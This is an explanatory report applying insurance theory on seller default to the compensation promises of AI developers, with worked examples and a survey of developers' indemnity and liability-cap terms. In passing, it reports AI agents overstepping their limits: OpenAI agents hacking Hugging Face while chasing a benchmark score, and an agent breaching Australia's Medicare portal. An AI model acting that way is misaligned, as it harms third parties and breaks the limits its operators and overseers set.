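# Seller Default in Insurance and the Credibility of AI Developers' Compensation Promises

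## Promises to pay, reserves and default

Seller default occurs when a party that sold protection against a loss fails to pay what it owes when the loss occurs. Insurers and reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, sometimes go bankrupt. Since the 1980s economists have asked how much cover a sensible buyer should take from a seller that might fail, and what form the contract should have. The same questions now arise about companies that develop artificial intelligence. A developer may agree by contract to pay for harm its systems cause, announce publicly that it will pay, or owe the money by law without having promised anything. All three are compensation promises, and each is worth only what the developer can pay after the harm has happened.

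Suppose a developer promises to pay for any harm done by its AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. Investors value the company at $200 billion. A year later, an agent working for a customer disables a payments network, and businesses across the country lose $20 billion. That is a tenth of the company's value when it made the promise, but in the same week customers cancel their subscriptions, a regulator orders the model offline, and investors who were about to put in new money pull out. Most of the $200 billion was based on a forecast of future profits that nobody believes any more. The company's remaining assets sell for $10 billion, and half of that must go to other creditors first, which leaves at most $5 billion to cover the $20 billion in losses. The company's value when it made the promise was therefore a poor guide to how much it could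 pay.

The company and the figures are invented, but people in the industry take the scenario seriously. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) relays an Axios report that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have privately planned how to handle the backlash after a catastrophic incident. They reportedly expect a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, internet access, or even power and water. Axios cited no specific sources, so the report is thin evidence of how likely such an event is.

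### The parts of an insurance contract

Under an ordinary fire policy, the buyer pays a premium now and the seller promises to cover some or all of a future loss, written X. Nobody knows the size of the loss in advance. It is zero in most years, but in a very bad year it can equal the value of the house. The promised payment, called the indemnity and written I(X), is fixed for every possible size of loss. Under full cover, the indemnity equals the loss. A deductible is the first part of any loss, which the buyer bears alone, and a policy limit is the most the seller will pay. With a deductible of $10,000 and a limit of $500,000, the seller pays nothing on a loss of $8,000, $90,000 on a loss of $100,000, and $500,000 on a loss of $800,000.

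Economists call a premium fair when it equals the average payment the seller can expect to make. Real premiums are higher, and the excess is called the loading. Kenneth Arrow (1963), in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*, attributed the loading to administrative costs, the cost of keeping capital tied up, and insurers' dislike of risk.

### How much cover to buy when the seller always pays

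Collins's *Insurance* gives the example of a $1,000,000 house with a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down, which an insurer offers to cover in full for $1,100. The fair premium is $1,000, so the buyer loses $100 on average, and someone who cared only about averages would refuse the offer.

An extra dollar matters more to most people after they lose a house than before. Economists represent this with a utility function, which measures how much a given amount of wealth is worth to its owner and rises more and more slowly as wealth grows. Under the expected-utility hypothesis, people weight the utility of each outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. A person with such a utility function is risk-averse, meaning they prefer receiving a gamble's average value for certain to taking the gamble.

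Suppose the owner of the house also has $562,500 in savings, and that utility is the square root of wealth. With the house intact, wealth is $1,562,500 and utility is 1,250. After a fire, wealth is $562,500 and utility is 750. Without insurance, the owner's expected utility is 0.999 × 1,250 + 0.001 × 750 = 1,249.5. A certain wealth of about $1,561,250 gives the same utility, so the owner would pay up to about $1,250 for full cover and gains by buying the $1,100 policy. A richer owner, with $5.25 million in savings, would pay at most $1,044 and would turn the policy down. In general, people whose aversion to a given risk declines as they get richer will pay less for full cover the richer they are. *Full Coverage for Minor, Recurrent Losses?* (2002), a University of Bergen note, lists this among the results of the Norwegian economist Jan Mossin.

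The best-known of those results, from Mossin's *Aspects of Rational Insurance Purchasing* (1968, reprinted 1992), is that a risk-averse buyer takes full cover at a fair price, but less than full cover if the premium includes a loading proportional to the cover. At a fair price, the buyer can move money from the no-fire state to the fire state at exactly the odds of a fire, and keeps doing so until marginal utility, the value of one more dollar, is the same in both. This happens when wealth is the same in both states, which requires full cover. A loading makes each dollar in the fire state more expensive, so the buyer stops earlier.

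How much earlier depends on the buyer. If the owner with $562,500 in savings can choose any amount of cover at the same 10 percent loading, the best choice is about $729,000, or 73 percent of the value of the house. At a loading of about 67 percent, the same owner buys nothing. Kahane, Schlesinger and Yanai (1987), in *Rudiments of Insurance Purchasing*, show that if the insurer charges a flat fee per contract with no percentage loading, full cover is the best choice for anyone who buys at all.

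Mossin's theorem determines how much of a loss to cover. Arrow studied which losses to cover when they vary in size. With a given budget, a buyer might cover half of every loss, all of the small ones, or only the large ones. Arrow proved that if the premium depends only on the average payout, a risk-averse buyer does best with full cover above a deductible. With a deductible d, the policy pays I(X) = max(X − d, 0) on a loss of X.

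The proof shows that any other policy can be improved. Suppose a policy pays something after one loss but leaves the buyer poorer after a different loss. The seller could pay slightly less in the first case and slightly more in the second, keeping the average payout, and therefore the premium, unchanged. The buyer would be better off, because each dollar is worth more to them when they are poorer. The only policy that cannot be improved this way is one where the buyer bears losses up to the deductible and the seller pays everything above it, however large. The buyer's wealth then never falls below a fixed level.

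That contract has no cap on the payment. Borch's *Optimal Insurance Arrangements* (1975) concluded that much of the insurance on sale might be a poor deal for buyers, particularly liability policies, whose upper limits may leave them with too little protection in a very unlikely catastrophe. Borch also thought it natural for an insurer to refuse to cover catastrophes for a very small premium.

Mossin and Arrow both assumed that the seller pays I(X) in full, whatever the loss X. *Optimal Reinsurance under Endogenous Default and Background Risk* (Liang, Ren and Zou, 2026) drops that assumption. It distinguishes the contractual indemnity, which the seller owes, from the actual indemnity, which the buyer receives. The seller defaults whenever the contractual indemnity exceeds its reserve. The assumption of full payment matters most for Arrow's contract, which concentrates the seller's payments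 on the largest losses.

### When the seller cannot pay

Insurance buyers pay first and collect later, if at all. Princeton University's lecture notes *Demand for Insurance* (2009) point out that such a contract needs an enforcer, because a seller who already has the premium would be tempted to keep it. Courts can usually prevent this, but they can do much less when a seller is willing to pay and has run out of money.

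Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares, but the company's creditors generally have no claim on the shareholders' houses, savings or other businesses. The same protection covers a parent company, unless it has guaranteed its subsidiary's debts or a court disregards the separation between them for a reason such as fraud. A compensation promise is therefore backed only by the assets of the company that made it and any insurance it holds.

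A company is insolvent when it cannot pay its debts as they fall due, or when its debts exceed its assets. Bankruptcy law then sets the order of payment. In the United States, roughly, lenders with collateral are paid first, up to the collateral's value. The costs of the bankruptcy itself are paid next, followed by certain wages and taxes. Unsecured creditors then share what remains in proportion to their claims, and shareholders get anything left after that. People the company has harmed are normally unsecured creditors, like its suppliers and ordinary bondholders, and the size or gravity of the harm does not raise their priority.

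In the payments network example, the developer's assets sold for $10 billion. Suppose lenders with a claim on its computer chips take $4 billion, and legal costs, wages and taxes take $1 billion. The remaining $5 billion is the reserve. The businesses that lost money claim $20 billion from it, and suppliers and bondholders claim $5 billion, so each of these claimants gets 20 cents on the dollar. The harmed businesses collect $4 billion, or four fifths of the reserve. In the theory of seller default, this share of the reserve is the recovery rate, τ.

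This also gives a first estimate of the promise's worth. If the chance of the accident was 1 in 100 when the developer made the promise, the expected payment was $200 million under the promise's wording but $40 million in practice. The company's $200 billion valuation that day was accurate but had almost no bearing on this estimate.

An AI company has already gone into bankruptcy with claims for harm pending. Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.ai, filed for Chapter 11 on October 12, 2026. This American procedure lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that families had sued the company, alleging that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using its chatbots. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion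 in 2023. When it filed, one of the few firm commitments it had was Disney's agreement to pay $20 million for a licence to its intellectual property. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) said that the company hoped to sell the business and would wind the platform down if no suitable bid came.

The company's bankruptcy probably had causes besides the lawsuits. In a court filing, it cited high costs together with "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement." Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), drawing on press coverage of a declaration by the chief executive, reports that the company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026 and was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August. The cause of the insolvency may make little difference to the families with claims against the company. It listed more than 200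 creditors, and the early filings left open how the court would treat the families' claims.

### Reading a developer's promise as insurance

The developer takes the place of the insurer. The loss X is the harm its systems cause, the indemnity is what it owes under a contract or court ruling, and a clause capping its liability works like a policy limit. Its reserve is the cash it holds and can raise, less what prior creditors take.

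Three kinds of party can be in the policyholder's position. The closest match is a business that uses the developer's agents, because it has a contract. The second is a third party without a contract. *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026) gives the example of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which about 700 OpenAI agents hacked while trying to score well on a benchmark. California sued OpenAI over the incident on November 16, 2026. The third is the state, which pays for emergency services and supports people who have lost their livelihoods and whom nobody else compensates. Hans-Werner Sinn (1982) made the underlying point about individuals, that welfare authorities who guarantee a minimum income carry part of a person's losses even without an insurance contract.

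The comparison fails in several places, beginning with the premium. In the model of Liang and colleagues, the premium adds to the insurer's reserve. A developer's customer pays for a service, and the subscription price includes any charge for a promise to compensate, with no separate sum going into a fund for claims. The customer also can't use the price to judge the risk of default. An insurer that might default has to charge less for its cover, and Liang and colleagues suggest scaling the premium down by the probability of default. By that rule, the $1,100 fire policy should cost $1,045 if the insurer has a 5 percent chance of failing. A customer can't identify a discount of this kind in the price of a chatbot.

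Third parties have a more basic problem because they never chose the cover or the seller. Mossin's and Arrow's results are advice for a buyer, who can take less cover or go to a stronger seller. A shopkeeper who cannot take payments because of somebody else's agent could only have bought separate insurance for the shop, and has no agreed indemnity. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that American law has few precedents on whether the developer or the customer who deployed an agent owes damages when it goes wrong. So even if someone can pay, a third party may not know what the indemnity I(X) is.

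Unlike a fire insurer, an AI developer helps to cause the losses it promises to cover. Arrow wrote that the insured event should ideally be outside the insured person's control, because that person might otherwise grow careless. With AI, the concern is instead that the seller might grow careless. A developer that must pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, but that reason weakens once the possible damage exceeds everything the company could lose.

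A common cause also undermines the usual way insurers stay solvent, which is to pool many largely independent risks so that total claims stay close to the average. An insurer with 10,000 houses in different towns, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down in a given year, can plan for about ten fires a year. A developer that runs 10,000 copies of one agent cannot plan this way, because a flaw in the model is in every copy and the same trigger may set off many of them at once. The Princeton notes treat large losses that strike many customers together as extremely rare, unless the risks are highly correlated. That exception applies to copies of a single model because they share the same flaws.

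## What AI developers have promised to customers, third parties and governments

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft each promise business customers that they will pay if someone sues the customer over copyright in an AI model's output. They promise much less for other kinds of harm. They have promised almost nothing to people who have no contract with them, or to governments whose computer systems an AI agent damages.

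### The copyright indemnity

Suppose an advertising agency uses a model to draft a short story, and a novelist sues the agency for copying a book. Under a copyright indemnity, the developer takes over the defence and pays any damages. Microsoft offered customers this protection in late 2023, and OpenAI, Adobe and others followed within months. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue that the indemnity became a competitive requirement because it gave customers a credible signal of quality. They report that smaller vendors bought insurance to make similarly credible offers. All three work with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which develops standards and audits for AI insurance, so they have a commercial interest in the argument. But if they are right about the smaller vendors, business customers already consider whether a vendor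 could afford to keep its promise.

A claim can be about a particular output, as the novelist's is, or about the developer's use of protected works to train the model. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover paying customers for both kinds of claim, as does Google Cloud's "two-pronged" protection. OpenAI's business agreement of May 2025 covers claims that its services infringe someone's intellectual property. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, extend this to outputs for companies that build on OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API), and for customers of ChatGPT Enterprise and its education and healthcare versions.

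The exclusions are broad. OpenAI does not pay if the customer should have known that the output was likely to infringe, ignored a safety filter, had no right to use its inputs, modified the output, or combined it with another company's products. Anthropic has similar exclusions and also excludes claims that arise from the customer's own inputs. Read literally, these clauses would leave little cover, because most businesses edit a draft before they publish it and every output depends partly on what the customer typed. Anthropic's wording is somewhat more favorable to customers because it withdraws cover only "to the extent" that the claim arises from an excluded cause. A private arbitrator would decide any dispute over how much of an infringement came from the model and how much from the prompt.

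AI developers often don't extend their compensation promises to new products, where they have the least experience of the risk. OpenAI excludes its beta services and the synthetic voices that customers make with its Prompt-to-Voice tool. Microsoft excludes its Early Access Previews, and Google Cloud covers its main models only in their generally available versions.

Microsoft's promise to defend customers against copyright claims carries conditions for those who build their own applications on its Azure OpenAI service. They must instruct the model not to infringe copyright, test the application for copied material and keep a report of the results. For text and code, they must also turn on particular filters. According to Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*, a customer who asks the company to defend a claim must show that it met these conditions. A fire insurer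 does much the same when it requires sprinklers and asks for proof of them after a fire.

Google's indemnity covers only paid use of the services on a published list, and use paid for with credits doesn't count. The April 2026 list from Google Cloud (2026) includes its platform for building AI agents, so the indemnity can cover text or images that an agent produces. Google withdraws cover if the customer keeps using an output after the rights holder complains, according to the wording in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*.

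| Developer | Who has cover | Claims covered | Main exclusions and conditions | Cap on total liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | API, ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare customers | Intellectual property claims over services or output | Modified or combined output; ignored filters; beta products; trademarks | Payments over the previous 12 months; indemnity exempt |
| Anthropic | Paying business customers | Intellectual property claims over services, training data or output | Customer's inputs; modified or combined output; patented inventions in an output; trademarks | Fees over the previous 12 months; indemnity exempt |
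| Google Cloud | Paying customers of listed services | Intellectual property claims over training data or output | Use after a complaint; no rights to the data used for customising a model; trademarks | An amount set in section 12.2 of its cloud terms |
| Microsoft | Customers of covered products | Intellectual property claims over output | Missing safeguards; output likely to infringe; early previews; trademarks | Payments over the previous 12 months; indemnity exempt under its 2019 agreement |

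### A year's fees for other losses

A customer can lose money in ways unrelated to copyright, such as when an AI agent deletes the customer's records or pays the wrong supplier. OpenAI and Anthropic limit their total liability for such losses to what the customer paid them over the previous 12 months. Microsoft sets the same limit for subscriptions, according to a clause reproduced by Law Insider, a database of contract wording. Google Cloud also limits its liability and has extended that limit to its Workspace office software.

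OpenAI and Anthropic also generally exclude indirect losses, such as lost profits. The developer owes at most the customer's direct loss or the past year's fees, whichever is smaller. But if a copyright judgment falls within the indemnity, the developer owes the full amount, however large.

If an AI agent corrupted the ordering system of a retailer that pays Anthropic $300,000 a year, the retailer might spend $1 million on repairs and lose $4 million in profits on missed sales. The contract excludes the lost profits, and its cap limits recovery of the repair costs to $300,000. The retailer would therefore recover at most 6 percent of its loss, and only if it showed that Anthropic was legally at fault or had broken the contract. If a novelist instead won $5 million from the same retailer over text in its catalogue, and no exclusion applied, Anthropic would owe all $5 million.

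OpenAI lifts both limits for gross negligence (extreme carelessness) and wilful misconduct. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded the same exceptions to the cap in 2026. Anthropic makes no such exception. Its cap covers negligence and strict product liability as far as the law allows. But California law, which governs its contracts with most customers outside Europe, does not let a company escape responsibility for fraud or deliberate injury. A customer who could prove gross negligence might therefore have a much larger claim against OpenAI than against Anthropic for the same loss.

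OpenAI does not indemnify individual ChatGPT users. Its *Terms of Use* (2026) limit its total liability to a user to the greater of $100 or what the user paid for the service in the past year. Someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240. Users also waive class actions, and must take most disputes to private arbitration unless they opt out within 30 days. Few people would go through arbitration for $240. The limits apply only as far as the law permits, and some states and countries don't allow them, so a user with a serious injury may be entitled to more.

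### Indemnities without a limit

The copyright indemnity comes close to Arrow's ideal policy because it has no deductible and OpenAI and Anthropic don't cap it. Of the promises in these contracts, it also depends most on the developer's ability to pay.

Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic disclosed uncapped indemnities in the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. The prospectus is part of the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the American securities regulator on October 26. Sellers also reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

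That settlement resolved claims against Anthropic itself. A developer would owe indemnities to customers on top of such a settlement, and might owe both at the same time. If a court ruled that a developer had broken the law by training a model on protected books, rights holders could sue the developer and many of its customers on the same grounds.

The assets available to pay a claim also depend on which company made the promise. For a customer in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, "Anthropic" in the commercial terms means Anthropic Ireland, Limited. A German customer with a large claim would have to rely on the Irish company's assets, unless the American parent had guaranteed the debt or chose to pay. The standard terms include no guarantee from the parent, and they don't require either company to hold insurance or set money aside. OpenAI lets customers cancel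 if it enters insolvency proceedings, but cancelling does not move a customer ahead of other creditors.

### What customers promise developers

Customers also indemnify developers, sometimes for the most damaging accidents. Microsoft defines high-risk use as any use in which a failure of its online service could cause death, serious injury, or physical or environmental damage. A customer who uses the service this way must cover Microsoft's damages and legal costs if anyone sues. This duty has no cap and applies even if the claim is that Microsoft designed the service negligently. If a hospital's software failed and injured patients sued Microsoft, the hospital could have to pay both sides' lawyers as well as the damages.

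OpenAI requires business customers to indemnify it for claims related to the applications they build on its models. Anthropic requires the same for claims related to a customer's inputs or to breaches of its usage policy. The caps do not apply to these duties either.

OpenAI has added a clause that makes customers responsible for its "dots" and other agentic features, specifically for the "actions they take and content they share" on the customer's behalf. Customers must also give clear instructions, set limits and supervise the work. ConductAtlas dates the change to September 30, 2026, a little over two months after OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face. Such a clause allocates responsibility between OpenAI and its customer, but it cannot take away a third party's right to sue OpenAI.

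In the payments network example, the developer might use such terms to pass part of the $20 billion in claims to the customer whose agent caused the outage. Most customers could not pay a bill that large. The developer would then be owed compensation by a customer that had itself run out of money, and the businesses that lost sales would be no better off.

### People without a contract

None of the four companies' standard terms includes a general promise to pay third parties for harm. The shopkeeper who cannot take payments has no contract to claim under, and Hugging Face had none when OpenAI's agents attacked it during a test. No customer had deployed those agents, so OpenAI could not pass the cost to anyone.

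Copyright owners are a partial exception, because a developer's promise to indemnify its customer can also make their claims worth more. Suppose the novelist wins $5 million from an advertising agency that has only $200,000. The novelist would collect at most $200,000 without an indemnity, but the developer pays the judgment if it has indemnified the agency. A patient or shopkeeper who won the same sum from the agency would still collect at most $200,000, because the indemnity covers only intellectual property claims.

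Strangers can sometimes claim more than customers, because they never agreed to a cap and a contract between two companies does not normally limit what an outsider can claim. If liability law makes the developer liable, the shopkeeper can claim the whole loss, while the customer who deployed the agent may be limited to a year's fees. A developer's largest debts after an accident could therefore be to people it had promised nothing.

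### Governments as buyers and as victims

A government that buys an AI service gets the same copyright cover and liability cap as a private company unless it negotiates better terms. American federal agencies have some protection against obligations they would owe the developer. The Anti-Deficiency Act forbids them to take on open-ended obligations that Congress has not funded, and federal procurement rules void clauses in standard software terms that would create such obligations. An agency can therefore usually ignore a clause that would make it indemnify the developer. This saves the agency money if someone sues, but does not increase what the developer owes the agency.

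A cap based on fees is particularly low for a public body that gets a service at a steep discount. At a token price of $1 a year, the cap would be $1. Microsoft's 2019 online agreement partly addressed this problem by setting a separate limit of $5,000 for free products.

Governments can also be victims without having a relevant contract. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

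Even a minor breach can cost a government money, because officials have to find out what the agent did, check the records and repair the portal. OpenAI's published indemnities would not pay for this work. They cover intellectual property claims against OpenAI's customers, and the breach was not such a claim. To recover its costs, Australia would need a legal claim or a voluntary payment. The published terms don't show whether OpenAI has privately offered such a payment.

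The United States has demanded more than any developer has promised. On October 9, 2026, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, President Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to report incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm". Eastland reports that the task force warned of unspecified consequences for companies that failed to do so.

The demand, read literally, covers customers, third parties and governments, with no cap and no exclusions. But a task force's statement does not legally oblige anyone to pay, so a victim would still need a law or a contract to sue under. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability law may be too weak for the federal government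 to act on harm by AI agents.

### Contracts, public pledges and offers of services

A customer can take a developer to court or arbitration over a broken contract, but a promise made only in a press release is much harder to enforce. A contract generally requires an offer, an acceptance and something given in exchange, and a company can announce a pledge without any of these. Courts sometimes hold companies to public statements that people reasonably relied on, but a claimant who learned of the pledge only after an accident would struggle to show reliance.

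Some pledges do become contracts. When Microsoft extended its copyright commitment to the Azure OpenAI service, it announced publicly that it would defend customers and "pay for any adverse judgments". It also put the commitment in its licensing terms, with the conditions about filters and testing. Google Cloud published its indemnities on its service terms page so that existing customers would have them without amending their agreements. In both cases, customers can rely on the contract instead of having to interpret the announcement.

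Anthropic can change its standard terms on 30 days' notice, though not retroactively. OpenAI promised in its 2025 business agreement not to materially reduce the output indemnity without the customer's written consent. A customer whose product will depend on a model for several years would have good reason to prefer OpenAI's commitment.

OpenAI's largest public pledge related to harm offers no compensation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that on September 3 the company committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its cybersecurity tools, training and technical support. US water utilities, electricity grid operators, state and local governments and community banks come first, and OpenAI plans to extend the programme to partner countries. The tools may prevent some attacks, which would greatly help a small utility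 that cannot afford a security team.

Victims of an attack cannot claim compensation from the $1 billion, however, and a utility that accepts the help gains no new right to payment if it is attacked anyway. If OpenAI supplies the tools under its standard business agreement, the subsidy also lowers the maximum the utility could recover for an ordinary failure of the service, because the agreement caps liability at what the customer has paid. A utility that paid $10,000 for a service normally priced at $100,000 could recover at most $10,000, a tenth of the usual limit.

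## How much cover to buy from a seller who may not pay

A business customer who doubts that a developer could pay a large claim still has to decide how far to rely on its indemnity. Economists have studied this choice for ordinary insurance. Under Mossin's theorem, a risk-averse buyer should take full cover at a fair price. Neil Doherty and Harris Schlesinger showed in *Rational Insurance Purchasing* (1990) that this advice does not hold when the insurer may default. If a defaulting insurer pays nothing, the buyer should take less than full cover, even at a price fairly discounted for the risk of default.

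The model covers other causes of non-payment besides insolvency. An insurer may contest a claim in court, or reject it because of an exclusion or waiting period that the buyer overlooked. The model would also cover a dispute over whether an AI developer's customer lost its copyright indemnity by modifying the AI's output.

### Why full cover is too much

The buyer has wealth W and faces a loss of L with probability p. After a loss, the seller pays with probability q and otherwise pays nothing. Full cover costs P, and the buyer can insure any share α of the loss for αP.

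| Outcome | Probability | Buyer's wealth |
|---|---|---|
| No loss | 1 − p | W₁ = W − αP |
| Loss, and the seller pays | pq | W₂ = W − αP − L + αL |
| Loss, and the seller does not pay | p(1 − q) | W₃ = W − αP − L |

The fair premium for full cover is P = pqL, because the seller pays L with probability pq. After a loss, an uninsured buyer has W − L. An insured buyer has more than that if the seller pays, but αP less if the seller defaults. Biffis and Millossovich (2011) point out in *Optimal insurance with counterparty default risk* that a buyer whose seller defaults bears the uncovered loss and has also wasted the premium.

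Insuring slightly more has a benefit and a cost. The benefit is a larger payment when the seller pays, which adds pqL·u′(W₂) to expected utility, where u′ is marginal utility. The cost is a higher premium in every outcome, which subtracts P[(1 − p)u′(W₁) + pq·u′(W₂) + p(1 − q)u′(W₃)]. Under full cover, W₁ and W₂ both equal W − P, and at the fair price pqL equals P. The benefit minus the cost, which is the slope of expected utility, then simplifies to:

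p(1 − q)P[u′(W − P) − u′(W − P − L)]

A dollar is worth more to a poorer person, so the bracket is negative. The slope is therefore also negative whenever q is below 1, and the buyer would do better with a little less cover. If q equals 1, the slope is zero and Mossin's advice holds.

A buyer with full cover is equally well off after a paid loss and after no loss, so moving a dollar between those outcomes makes almost no difference. But buying less cover also lowers the premium, and the money saved matters most after an unpaid loss, when the buyer is poorest.

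Suppose that utility is the natural logarithm of wealth, W is 100, L is 80 and p is 0.1. If the seller pays nine times in ten, full cover costs 7.2, and the best share of the loss to insure, α, solves 0.91/(20 + 72.8α) = 0.9/(100 − 7.2α) + 0.01/(20 − 7.2α), which gives about 93 percent. If the seller pays half the time, the best share is about 76 percent.

| Chance the seller pays (q) | Fair price of full cover | Best share | Wealth after no loss | Wealth after a paid loss | Wealth after an unpaid loss |
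|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 100% | 92.0 | 92.0 | – |
| 0.9 | 7.2 | 93% | 93.3 | 87.6 | 13.3 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 76% | 97.0 | 77.7 | 17.0 |

The buyer still wants this much cover from a seller that fails half the time because the price is halved, but that cover is worth much less than reliable cover. Going uninsured is as good to this buyer as a guaranteed wealth of 85.1. Reliable cover raises that figure by 6.9, while the best available cover from the unreliable seller raises it by only 2.8. Default therefore removes three fifths of the benefit but reduces the best share to insure by only a quarter, so the amount of cover people buy is a poor guide to how much default harms them.

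Without the discount, the buyer would pay the default-free price of 8 for full cover, and the best share would fall to about 81 percent when q is 0.9 and to about 25 percent when q is 0.5. A developer's customer may be getting no such discount, and so has good reason to rely on the promise less than the table suggests.

### When a failed seller pays part of the claim

The result also depends on a defaulting seller paying nothing. Suppose instead that a failed seller pays 20 cents on the dollar, as the bankrupt developer did in the earlier payments network example, and that q is 0.9. The fair price of each dollar of cover is then 9.2 cents. After a default, an extra dollar of cover brings in 20 cents, which is more than the buyer paid for it, so it now helps in the worst outcome. The best share of the loss to cover rises to about 103 percent.

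More generally, if a failed seller pays a fraction r of each claim, buying more than full cover is best at a fair price whenever r exceeds pq/(1 − p(1 − q)). Olivier Mahul and Brian Wright derived this threshold in 2007. It is about 9 percent in this example and lower for rarer losses. Insurers rarely let anyone claim more than they lost, so the practical advice would be to buy full cover. But this result assumes that r is a fixed share of the claim, whereas the recovery rate τ is a share of the reserve. That assumption is hard to defend when claims far exceed the reserve.

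### Why cautious buyers may buy less

In Mossin's model, a more risk-averse person buys at least as much cover as a less risk-averse one. If the insurer might default, the more risk-averse person can end up buying less, because insured people then risk losing the premium as well as the insured property, and a more risk-averse buyer gives more weight to that outcome.

Schlesinger and Schulenburg (1987), in *Risk Aversion and the Purchase of Risky Insurance*, simulated buyers with a 20 percent chance of loss and a 30 percent loading on the premium. When the insurer always paid, the best share of the loss to insure rose steadily with risk aversion, from 52 percent to 95 percent. When a tenth of losses went unpaid, the best share peaked at about 77 percent and then fell as risk aversion increased further. By their formula, the most risk-averse buyer in the simulation would insure only about 52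 percent in this second case, little more than the least risk-averse buyer.

They cautioned against reading much into this, because the decline began at levels of risk aversion far above what economists think realistic and they could not find an example with more plausible numbers. They also showed that the usual results return if the buyer gets the premium back whenever a claim isn't paid, as happens under some life insurance contracts when the cause of death is excluded. But an insolvent seller may not have the money for refunds either.

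Default also complicates other standard predictions. Doherty and Schlesinger found that the best share of a loss to insure need not fall steadily as default becomes more likely, since the fair price falls too. They also found that richer people need not buy less cover, even if they are less averse to risk, because they can better afford to lose the premium.

### When the buyer does not know the chance of default

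So far the buyer has known q, but few people know the chance that their insurer will fail. Peter and Ying (2017) studied this case in *Optimal Insurance Demand when Contract Nonperformance Risk is Perceived as Ambiguous*. Economists call uncertainty about a probability "ambiguity", and many people dislike it even when the average chance stays the same.

In the log-utility example, suppose the buyer thinks the chance of default is equally likely to be 5 percent or 15 percent. Someone indifferent to ambiguity would use the average, 10 percent, and insure 93 percent of the loss. An ambiguity-averse buyer gives extra weight to the worse possibility. If the weights are 60 and 40 instead of 50 and 50, the buyer acts as though the chance were 11 percent and insures about 91 percent at the same price. Peter and Ying proved that an ambiguity-averse buyer always takes less cover than if the chance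 were known to equal the average. The version published in 2020, *Do You Trust Your Insurer?*, adds that making an already ambiguous chance more ambiguous may raise or lower demand.

The buyer and seller may also disagree about the chance of default. Dai and Watt (2023), in *Adverse Selection with the Boot on the Other Foot*, argue that insurers know their own chance of defaulting better than their customers do. If the seller in the example sets its price for a 10 percent chance of default and the buyer believes it is 20 percent, the best share drops to about 75 percent. If both believed it was 20 percent, the price would be lower and the best share would be about 87 percent. A sound seller may therefore lose business because it cannot convince buyers that it is sound.

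In *Optimal Insurance with Divergent Beliefs about Insurer Total Default Risk*, Cummins and Mahul (2003) worked out how the best contract changes when losses vary in size and the buyer and insurer disagree about the insurer's risk of default. For each extra dollar of loss above the deductible, a buyer more pessimistic than the insurer should get less than a dollar of extra cover, and a more optimistic buyer should get more than a dollar. If they agree, the best contract is again Arrow's.

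An experiment in the Philippines suggests that not knowing the chance of default can deter insurance buyers about as much as the default risk itself. Biener, Landmann and Santana (2019), in *Contract Nonperformance Risk and Uncertainty in Insurance Markets*, gave 816 villagers 210 pesos each, close to a day's minimum wage in farming, and a 30 percent chance of losing 150. They could insure the whole loss or none of it. Participants chose to buy in about 88 percent of decisions when the insurer always paid and the premium was 60 pesos. They bought in 71 percent when there was a known 10 percent chance of non-payment, although the premium was only 50 pesos, a bigger discount than the default risk justified. They bought in 56 percent when they did not know the chance of non-payment.

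The last drop is less certain because its p-value of 0.062 is just above the usual threshold for statistical significance. The drop did not shrink over six rounds, even though participants could compare experiences after the first round. Biener and colleagues attribute this to participants' pessimistic starting beliefs and their tendency to ignore other people's results.

### What people will pay for insurance that might fail

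Expected-utility theory implies that a 1 percent chance of default should reduce what people will pay for insurance by about 1 percent. Wakker, Thaler and Tversky (1997), in *Probabilistic Insurance*, asked 86 Stanford students to imagine owning a $125,000 house with a 1 in 200 chance of fire each year. The median they would pay was $700 for ordinary cover and $500 for a policy with a 1 percent chance of not paying after a fire. With logarithmic utility, someone willing to pay $700 for the ordinary policy should be willing to pay about $693 for the risky one. Other plausible utility functions gave similar answers.

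Experience with financial risk made little difference. In a separate survey, 75 money managers wanted about 25 percent off insurance for an international investment when the insurance carried the same default risk. How the shortfall arose mattered much more. Among 57 MBA students, the median valuation of a policy with a 99 percent chance of paying was half the price of ordinary cover. For a policy that paid 99 percent of every claim, it was 95 percent of that price, even though the two policies have the same expected payment.

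Wakker and colleagues explain the gap with prospect theory, an alternative to expected utility in which people give small probabilities too much weight. The chance of a fire followed by a refusal to pay is only 1 in 20,000. Using a weighting formula that fits other experiments, they calculated that people would pay about 77 percent of the ordinary price, or $540 in the students' case. That is much closer to $500 than the standard prediction is.

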